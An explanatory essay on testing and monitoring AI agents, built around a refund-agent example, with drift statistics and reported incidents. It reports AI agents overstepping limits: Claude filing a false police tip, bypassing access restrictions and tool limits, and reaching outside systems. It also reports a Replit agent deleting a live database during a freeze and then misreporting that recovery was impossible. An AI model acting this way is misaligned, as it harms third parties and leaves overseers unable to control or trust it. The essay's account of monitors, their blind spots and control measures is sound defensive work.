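### How a drift detector works

Rule monitors check one action at a time. They don't show whether the agent is making more mistakes of a kind that no rule covers, such as refunding customers for damage the customers caused. To find that out, the shop has to compare the agent's actions across different periods.

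It starts with a baseline, such as the share of wrong refunds in October. It then chooses a statistic to compare with the baseline, sets a threshold, and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses it. Suppose staff check 2,300 refunds from October and find 23 wrong (1%), then check 2,300 from January and find 46 wrong (2%). The usual statistic divides the difference by its expected random variation, using the combined rate of 1.5%:

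z = (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ √(2 × 0.015 × 0.985 ÷ 2,300) ≈ 2.8

A common threshold is 1.96, which *z* would exceed in either direction 5% of the time by chance alone. The result is well above it, so the detector raises an alarm. If staff had checked only 200 refunds in each month and found two and then four wrong, *z* would be about 0.8 and the detector would not raise an alarm, even though the rate had doubled.

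The number of refunds needed follows from how reliably the shop wants to detect the change. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at that threshold, each period needs about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 0.84 comes from the 80%. For a rise from 1% to 2% this gives

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

A shop whose staff check 100 refunds a week would need 23 weeks to collect that many, and the agent would be making twice as many mistakes throughout. Larger changes show up sooner, but a slow doubling of a small error rate, which is what many people mean by drift, is hard to detect quickly.

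Testing every week also makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed, each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one over 52 independent weekly tests is about 93%. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to 3 cuts this to about 13%, but each comparison then needs about 4,350 refunds per period, so the shop must either check more refunds or take longer to detect a change.

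### Where the labels come from

The calculation above needs a label for each refund, meaning a judgement of whether the refund was right. The shop could get these labels from customers, accounts, staff or another model, and each source has its own bias.

Customers complain when they get too little money but rarely when they get too much. Pop-up surveys have a similar problem. A participant in the workshops behind the monitoring report by Rao and colleagues expected only unhappy people to answer them. The $90 that the kettle customer received will eventually show up in the accounts, but perhaps not until the end of the month.

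Staff who check a random sample give the most useful labels, because the sample includes the mistakes nobody complained about. Checking 2,300 refunds at three minutes each takes 115 hours. Using a model costs much less, but its errors make a change in the rate of wrong refunds harder to detect. If the model catches 95% of wrong refunds and mislabels 1% of good ones, a real rise from 1% to 2% will look like a rise from 1.9% to 2.9%. The shop then needs about 4,200 labelled refunds per period instead of 2,300. It may also get a false alarm if the supplier updates the model and its labels change.

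Some statistics can be monitored without labels, such as the share of requests the agent passes to staff. If this share rises from its usual 10% to 15%, about 680 requests in each period are enough to detect the change. The shop can then start checking refunds by hand, although the rise doesn't show that the agent is making mistakes, since there may just be more requests about presents.

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector of this kind for coding agents, built by a small company. Its baseline is two sets of sentences, one describing good behaviour and the other describing bad behaviour, such as "I see systemctl active and assume deploy succeeded". The software measures how similar each user request is to these sentences. The score is the average similarity to the three closest good sentences minus the average for the three closest bad ones. A score below −0.032 triggers an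 alert, as does a very close match with any single bad sentence. The user can then mark the alert as right or wrong, and the system adjusts the weight of the sentences that caused it.

The detector scored 0.83 on records of real coding sessions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model supplied the labels for that test, so the score partly measures agreement between two pieces of software. A more basic limitation is that the detector scores only the user's requests, not what the agent does in response. It might flag a conversation heading towards a familiar mistake, but it would miss an agent that started answering ordinary requests badly.

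The choice of baseline mattered most. With general maxims such as "verify before claiming done" as the baseline, the detector did no better than chance on invented requests. When Wang rewrote the maxims as full sentences describing concrete actions, the score rose to 0.79.

### What practitioners say is missing

The report by Rao and colleagues shows which problems people raised with monitoring, but not how common each one is. Several of these problems would affect even a small shop.

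The participants said there were no agreed standards for monitoring. They often didn't know what to measure, which tools to trust or what to do when a monitor found something odd. Which measures are useful also depends on the agent's job. The share of requests passed to staff is informative for an agent that handles refunds but may be meaningless for one that writes code. Two suppliers can therefore both advertise "continuous monitoring" and measure different things.

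Visibility is poor partly because of how companies divide the work. The model's supplier doesn't see what happens to the refunds, and the shop has no view of the model's internals. The logs may be split among the email provider, the payment company and the program that runs the agent, and somebody has to match them up before rule 6 can work. Staff may also paste customers' emails into AI tools on their personal accounts, which leaves no trace in the shop's records.

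Participants asked how to set baselines and thresholds for drift and how to tell when a model has become stale. The formulas above give the number of cases needed to detect a doubling of the error rate, but the shop still has to decide whether a doubling is the change it cares about. The report also notes that correct labels are often late, expensive or unavailable.

Monitoring can harm customers' privacy. A full record of the refund agent's work contains names, addresses and complaints, and times and other details can identify someone even without a name. The shop can limit this by recording only what is needed to check each rule. Checking the refund limit requires an order number, an amount and any approvals. It is harder to limit recording for the rule against disclosing orders to strangers, because a monitor has to read the agent's replies to check it.

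Staffing may be the hardest problem for a small company. Participants had trouble hiring experts and training existing employees, and one warned that a shortage of experts could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence". People also struggle to keep up with a system that acts faster than they can read. The shop should therefore work out how many alerts its staff can investigate in a week before it chooses a threshold. If they have time for 50 and the monitor produces 1,000, they will leave most of the alerts unread, including most of those that point to real problems.

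## The case for using the checks together, and how far it holds

A shop that already has more alerts than its staff can read may wonder why it should also pay for tests before release. The usual answer is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Checks before release cover only the rules and conditions that somebody foresaw.
2. The agent, its customers and its attackers change after release.
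3. Monitoring covers real use, but it needs a baseline, and it often reveals harm only after the agent has caused it.
4. Checks before release and monitoring therefore each supply what the other lacks, so an organisation needs both.

Model updates, lost instructions and seasonal changes in customers' requests all support the second premise. The first premise is slightly too strong. The proof about the refund filter holds for every email, including emails nobody imagined, and penetration testers are hired to think of things that the people who wrote the specification didn't. The premise does hold for rules, because a verifier won't check that refunds stay below the purchase price until somebody writes that rule down.

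The third premise also needs a qualification, because the shop could skip testing and take its baseline from the agent's first month of live use. But a drift detector would then treat any fault present from the start as normal. If the agent has paid twice after every timeout since its launch, the rate of double refunds never changes and the detector never raises an alarm. The shop therefore needs the specification as a standard that doesn't come from the agent's own behaviour.

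Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because each check must also find enough faults that the other misses to be worth running. That depends on how often both checks miss the same faults.

### Who makes the argument, and on what evidence

Rao and colleagues make the most direct argument for using the checks together in NIST's report on monitoring. They say that evaluations before release are valuable but mostly take place in controlled environments, which can't account for the variety of real use. They consider it necessary to repeat testing after release, and they want the findings to improve both the system and the next round of tests.

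The report cites accounts of released models that made things up, flattered users, made false claims or had security flaws, some of them after extensive testing. This is good evidence that tests before release miss problems. It doesn't show how many failures an organisation avoids by adding monitoring, which would require comparing organisations that do both with organisations that only test before release. The report also says that people across the industry agree on the need for monitoring. About 200 outside experts attended the workshops behind it, but the workshops were about monitoring, so most attendees presumably already thought it worthwhile.

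People who build verification tools often design them for both stages. VeriGuard is an example, though its experiment didn't show that the proof made agents safer. Vendors such as Exabeam also argue for using the checks together, and they gain when customers want both.

Documented failures are another kind of evidence, though a biased one. They include only cases that got past the checks in place, and in hindsight almost any check seems like it would have worked. The judgements below about which check could have helped are inferences from public accounts.

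### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model to generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. The police site marked the tip as spam.

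The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to notify the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude acted on real websites in unintended ways. Claude also ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, got round a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used URL shorteners to avoid the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents,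 the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Outsiders therefore can't work out how common this behaviour is.

The review that found most of the cases began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to ordinary tasks. Starting with the riskiest runs was sensible, but it may be one reason a false tip from a routine task went unnoticed for so long.

Verification could probably have shown the problem before the run, but only if someone had first written a rule such as "submit nothing to websites that belong to other people". Comparing the set-up with that rule would have shown that the agent could submit forms on live sites. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, says Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures.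 Anthropic also notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so clear test instructions can't be the only defence.

A penetration test would probably have shown nothing useful, because nobody attacked the agent. A monitor that held every form until a person approved it would have stopped the tip. A daily review of transcripts would have cut the delay from 72 days to one, but the police would still have received the tip.

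### A simulation connected to the real internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

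Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It had used an agent to find those transcripts quickly, but the agent's search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

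Here a small check before each test would probably have done more than the huge search afterwards. A script inside the simulation could have tried to open a public web page. If the page had loaded, the testers would have known that the simulation wasn't closed. This check verifies the agent's surroundings rather than the agent, and people easily skip it because everyone involved already believes the simulation is closed.

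The first scan also failed because it didn't include the relevant transcripts, and better detection rules wouldn't have fixed that. The refund shop would have the same problem if it monitored refunds requested by email but not those requested through a web form the agent also handled.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the breach began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and a tampered advertising tool to reach engineers' computers, and the breach grew through September and October. They used an internal AI tool to reach the systems that control the exchange's wallets (Betz, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*, 2026; Radar Digital, *Binance details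 US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview*, 2026).

Comparing the AI tool's permissions with its purpose could have helped if the tool had more access than it needed. If engineers did need the tool to work on wallet systems, the comparison would have revealed no problem.

A penetration test that started from an engineer's hijacked computer would probably have had the best chance of finding this route in advance. Testers who could only send messages to the tool from outside would have missed it. The equivalent for the refund agent is a test that starts with a staff member's stolen password, which the engagement described earlier did not include.

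There were months in which monitoring might have caught the hackers. Sudden questions to an AI tool about unfamiliar wallet systems from an engineer's account might have stood out, though they might not have if the hackers imitated the engineer's normal work. There was much less time once the withdrawals began. Radar Digital says they continued for nearly four hours, while The Straits Times says the funds were stolen in minutes, so much of the money may have gone before anyone could respond.

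The agent was also only one part of this attack. Fake job interviews are a well-known trick, and checks on AI agents don't stop engineers from falling for them.

### A deleted database

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, reported in July 2025 that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

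No attacker was involved, and the agent already had the access it used, since building Lemkin's application required changing its database. A verifier could have seen beforehand that the freeze existed only as a message to the agent, much as the refund agent's $200 limit existed only in its instructions. A log would have recorded the deletion but not prevented it. A rule monitor could have prevented it if it had been set to block every change during the freeze. The ability to restore the data limited the harm more than any check did.

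In three of the four cases, all but Binance's, the set-up had a weakness that somebody could have seen before the run. Either only written instructions restrained the agent, or its environment was not what people believed. None of the four appears to involve an agent that gradually got worse. Four chosen cases can't show how common each kind of failure is, but they support the first premise better than the second. They are also a reason to check an agent's permissions before paying for an elaborate drift detector.

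### When both checks miss the same faults

Suppose verification misses 20% of the refund agent's faults and monitoring misses 30%. If the misses are independent, both checks miss

0.20 × 0.30 = 6%

Now suppose that a tenth of all faults break no written rule, like the double refund, and that both checks rely on the written rules. Neither check can find any of these. To keep the same totals, verification must miss 11.1% of the other faults and monitoring 22.2%:

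verification misses: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111 ≈ 20%
monitoring misses: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.222 ≈ 30%
both miss: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111 × 0.222 ≈ 12%

Each check is exactly as good as before, but twice as many faults get past both of them.

Bev Littlewood, Peter Popov, Lorenzo Strigini and Nick Shryane worked out the general case in *Modeling the Effects of Combining Diverse Software Fault Detection Techniques*, a paper from 2000 about conventional software. Their model allows some faults to be harder to find than others. For a given fault, let *v* be the probability that verification misses it and *m* the probability that monitoring does. Averaged over all faults, the share that both miss is

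E[*vm*] = E[*v*] × E[*m*] + Cov(*v*, *m*)

E means the average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when faults that are hard for one check to catch also tend to be hard for the other. In the example, the covariance is about 0.06, which is the whole difference between 6% and 12%.

The formula implies that repeating the same kind of check helps less than independence would suggest, because the faults that survive the first round are mostly ones that this check is bad at finding. It also implies that two different checks can do better than independence would suggest if each is good at finding the faults the other tends to miss. Suppose half of the agent's faults are in its permissions and half are in how it handles conversations. Verification catches all the permission faults but misses 40% of the conversation faults, while monitoring misses 60% of the permission faults but catches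 all the conversation faults. The overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%, but together the two checks catch every fault.

This affects where the shop should spend its money. If it improved both checks so that they missed half as many of the faults that break a rule, the share that escapes both would fall only from 12% to 10.6%. If it instead left the checks as they were and wrote rules for half of the faults that break none, the share would fall to 7.3%.

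It could also monitor something that doesn't depend on the rules. A staff member who reads a random sample of refunds and asks whether each amount was right can notice the $90 kettle, which a check for broken rules would miss. The accounts and customers' complaints help for the same reason.

A shop can't easily measure how large its own blind spot is. A standard method, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose the agent has 100 faults. Verification finds 80 and monitoring 70, with about 62 in common, so together they find about 88. The estimate of the total is

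80 × 70 ÷ 62 ≈ 90

The shop would conclude that about two faults remain when there are 12, because the method leaves out the ten that neither check can detect.

These percentages are invented, and real ones would vary with the agent and the checks. The example shows only that an organisation can't multiply two miss rates unless it has reason to think the misses are unrelated.

### One requirement for both tests and controls

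Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes how two of the company's open-source tools connect tests before release with controls on the live agent. ASSERT generates test conversations from a written requirement, runs the agent on them, records its tool calls, and has a judge decide which runs broke the requirement. Agent Control Specification (ACS) enforces requirements while the agent works, using a fixed rule when a field in the data is enough to decide and a model classifier when it isn't.

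In Microsoft's demonstration, a bank's support agent has to verify authorisation before it reads or changes the data of any customer in a sensitive risk tier. The bank's developers had written a correct check for deposit accounts, but the services added later for loans, brokerage accounts and client records never called it. The requirement didn't mention any particular service, so ASSERT's tests covered all of them and exposed the gap.

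On 72 test prompts, the agent broke the requirement 8% of the time. A warning in its instructions reduced that to 6%, and an ACS rule that applied to every service reduced it to zero. None of the three versions refused legitimate requests.

The second problem was harder because it involved people who claimed authority they hadn't proved. No field in the data separated genuine requests from bullying ones, so ACS used a classifier. On 120 new cases, the classifier and a stricter set of instructions each stopped every forbidden action. The agent mishandled 27% of the legitimate cases with the classifier, the same rate as the original agent, and 47% with the stricter instructions. Failing 27% of legitimate cases means the agent also has other problems, which the classifier didn't fix.

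The demonstration makes a good case for sharing a requirement between checks. Someone who tests only for forbidden behaviour would have rated the two fixes in the second experiment equally. Sharing a requirement also saves the team from translating its policy twice and lets it rerun the same tests whenever the agent changes. Microsoft presents the results as an illustration on synthetic cases, not as an estimate of how often real bank agents fail.

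A mistake in the requirement can affect both the tests and the control. If the bank has put a customer in the wrong risk tier, the control will let the agent read the record, and a test that relies on the same tier will count this as correct.

The published rule could allow a smaller version of this. If a record has no risk tier, the rule treats the customer as "standard" and allows the read. That causes no trouble in the demonstration, where every service supplies the field, but the control would miss a new service that left it out, just as the deposit check missed loans. It would be safer for the rule to block records without a risk tier and for the team to test that case.

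The refund shop would face the same risk if it generated both its tests and its monitor from its six rules. Both would wrongly accept the double refund. Agreement between checks is good evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed. The shop should therefore have somebody write a few test cases from customers' complaints and the accounts, without looking at the rules. Microsoft's related advice is to test a control on cases that weren't used to design it.

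### From an alert to a new release

Monitoring improves later tests only if somebody turns what it finds into a test. For the double refund, the shop could do this in seven steps:

1. The accountant reports that a customer received $90 for a $45 kettle. A staff member saves the trajectory, the payment records and the versions of the model, instructions and rules.
2. The staff member works out what went wrong. The agent obeyed every rule, so the specification is incomplete. If it had broken one, the shop would repair the agent or its controls and leave the rule alone.
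3. Someone searches past payments for other orders with two identical refunds, because the accountant may have noticed only one case of many.
4. A developer writes a test in which the payment system reports a timeout after the money has gone out, and runs it on the current agent. The test should fail. If it passes, it doesn't reproduce the fault.
5. The shop adds a rule that refunds on an order must never exceed what the customer paid. The monitor gets the same rule.
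6. The developer gives each refund a reference number. The new test and all the old ones must now pass.
7. The shop releases the new version to a small share of customers, watches the repeated payments for a week or two, and then extends it to everyone.

The fourth step is easy to skip because people who find a fault want to repair it straight away. But a test that has never failed is weak evidence that the repair worked.

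Anthropic's response to its incidents shows part of this loop at a larger scale. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests and found more configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

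According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case described in the October report. Rerunning those cases is the right regression test, but the developers presumably knew them when they built the tools, so the result is little evidence of how well the tools would handle a new kind of unwanted action. A set of tests built only from past alerts has the same weakness. It can grow for years and still miss a kind of fault that never triggers an alert. The shop still needs new scenarios and, occasionally, a new attacker.

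The loop also has to be fast enough. If the agent pays 2,300 refunds a month and 1 in 200 payments times out, it makes about 12 double refunds a month, which cost $540 at $45 each. A month's delay is tolerable at that cost, but it wouldn't be if each mistake sent a customer's address to a stranger.

### Is it worth the cost?

The case for using the checks together often doesn't fully hold for a small shop. Suppose an outside penetration test takes two testers ten days each and costs $20,000. The attack described earlier could have cost the shop $45,000. If the test's only benefit were preventing that theft, it would pay for itself only if the theft had at least a 44% chance of happening otherwise (20,000 ÷ 45,000), and few small shops face a risk that high.

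A verifier who reads the refund tool's definition can find the dangerous destination field in about an hour, and a developer can remove it in a day. The shop should do this before it hires testers, who would otherwise spend expensive days proving that the field is a problem. Once the field is gone, the shop has less to lose and may reasonably buy a shorter test or none.

Checking 100 refunds a week at three minutes each takes staff five hours, which costs $125 at $25 an hour. If the agent pays 530 refunds a week and 1% of them waste $45 each, the shop loses about $240 a week. The checks pay for themselves only if they lead to repairs that prevent more than half of that loss. After a few quiet months, the shop might well check 100 refunds a month instead, and return to weekly checks after an update.

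These sums leave out embarrassment, legal trouble and harm to customers, which are hard to price and can matter more than the refunds. An organisation whose agent handles medical records can't estimate its possible losses from the cost of a kettle. But the calculation shows that "use every check" is poor advice without some idea of what each check could save.

### False confidence and stale results

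A second check can make people careless about the first. Suppose the shop relies on its monitor and tests less thoroughly, so that verification misses 40% of faults instead of 20%. With the same blind spot as before, about 17% of faults escape both checks. Careful verification alone would have missed 20%, so the shop has lost more than half the benefit of adding a monitor. The best protection is to write down what each check covers and to judge each one as if the other didn't exist.

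A related objection is that test results arrive out of date, because a shop that keeps up with new models may be about to replace the agent the testers examined.

This is a good reason not to pay for a long report shortly before an upgrade. It is a weaker argument against testing in general, because the shop keeps the test cases, the rules and the successful attack emails and can cheaply reuse them on the new agent. A removed destination field also stays removed when the model changes. The objection applies to monitoring too, since a fault that takes 72 days to find may belong to a version that customers no longer use.

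### Would strict permissions be enough?

The most serious objection to combining checks is that a well-restricted agent needs few of them. If the refund tool can pay only the original card, an email can't make the agent pay a stranger. If the payment system also refuses any total above the purchase price, a timeout can't make the agent pay twice. With both restrictions in place, the shop doesn't have to know how often the model would attempt either payment.

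The objection is largely right about those two harms, and is a reason to put restrictions first. But someone still has to check that the restrictions exist and cover every route. Microsoft's bank had a sound check on deposit accounts and none on loans. Anthropic's hacking tests relied on a network restriction that wasn't in place. Strict permissions therefore replace some testing of the model with testing of the permissions, which usually takes less work and gives a clearer result.

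They also can't remove the access the agent needs for its job. The refund agent has to pay some customers and decline others, so it can pay the wrong ones. Replit's agent had to change a database to build an application. A tighter permission could have protected the live copy, as Replit's later separation of the databases does, but the agent could still have ruined the development copy. For the actions the agent is allowed to take, the shop needs either a person's approval or a way to measure how good the agent's decisions are.

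A shop that uses a monitor to block bad actions still needs to test it before release. Without those tests, the shop doesn't know whether the monitor blocks the right actions, and its first customers would be exposed to any mistakes.

### When one check is enough and when monitoring is too late

How much checking an action deserves depends mainly on what a mistake costs and whether anyone can undo it. For the refund shop, a reasonable minimum might look like this:

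| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Sort emails by topic | Yes, in seconds | Staff correct mistakes as they notice them |
| Draft replies for staff to send | Yes, until someone sends them | A few trial emails, then an occasional sample |
| Refund up to $200 to the original card | Sometimes | Verification of the limits, a monitor that can block payments, and a sample of refunds |
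| Send order details to a customer | No | Verification, an attack test, and a check before each reply leaves |
| Delete order records | Only from a backup | No permission to delete, or a person's approval each time |

For the first two rows, monitoring alone is enough, and the shop could reasonably start using the agent the same afternoon. It should still consider what happens to the agent's output afterward. A missorted email is easy to move back, but if it is a legal notice, the deadline may pass before anyone opens the folder. Small mistakes also add up. An error that wastes ten cents costs $1,000 a day if it happens 10,000 times a day.

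For the last two rows, an alert after the event is too late. More generally, monitoring can prevent permanent harm only if

time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm is permanent

The shop can sometimes delay the point at which an action becomes irreversible. If it sends refunds to the payment company once a day at midnight, a staff member who sees an alert at five o'clock has seven hours to cancel a bad one. Customers wait a few hours longer, but a slow and fairly cheap monitor can then prevent losses instead of just recording them. Similarly, a system can keep deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. An exchange can delay unusually large withdrawals, although customers who want their money immediately will object.

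A later check can't undo a disclosure, though. If the refund agent emails a customer's new address to a violent former partner, finding the email the next morning doesn't make the address secret again. The shop has to check the reply before it goes out, or give the agent a lookup tool that never returns addresses.
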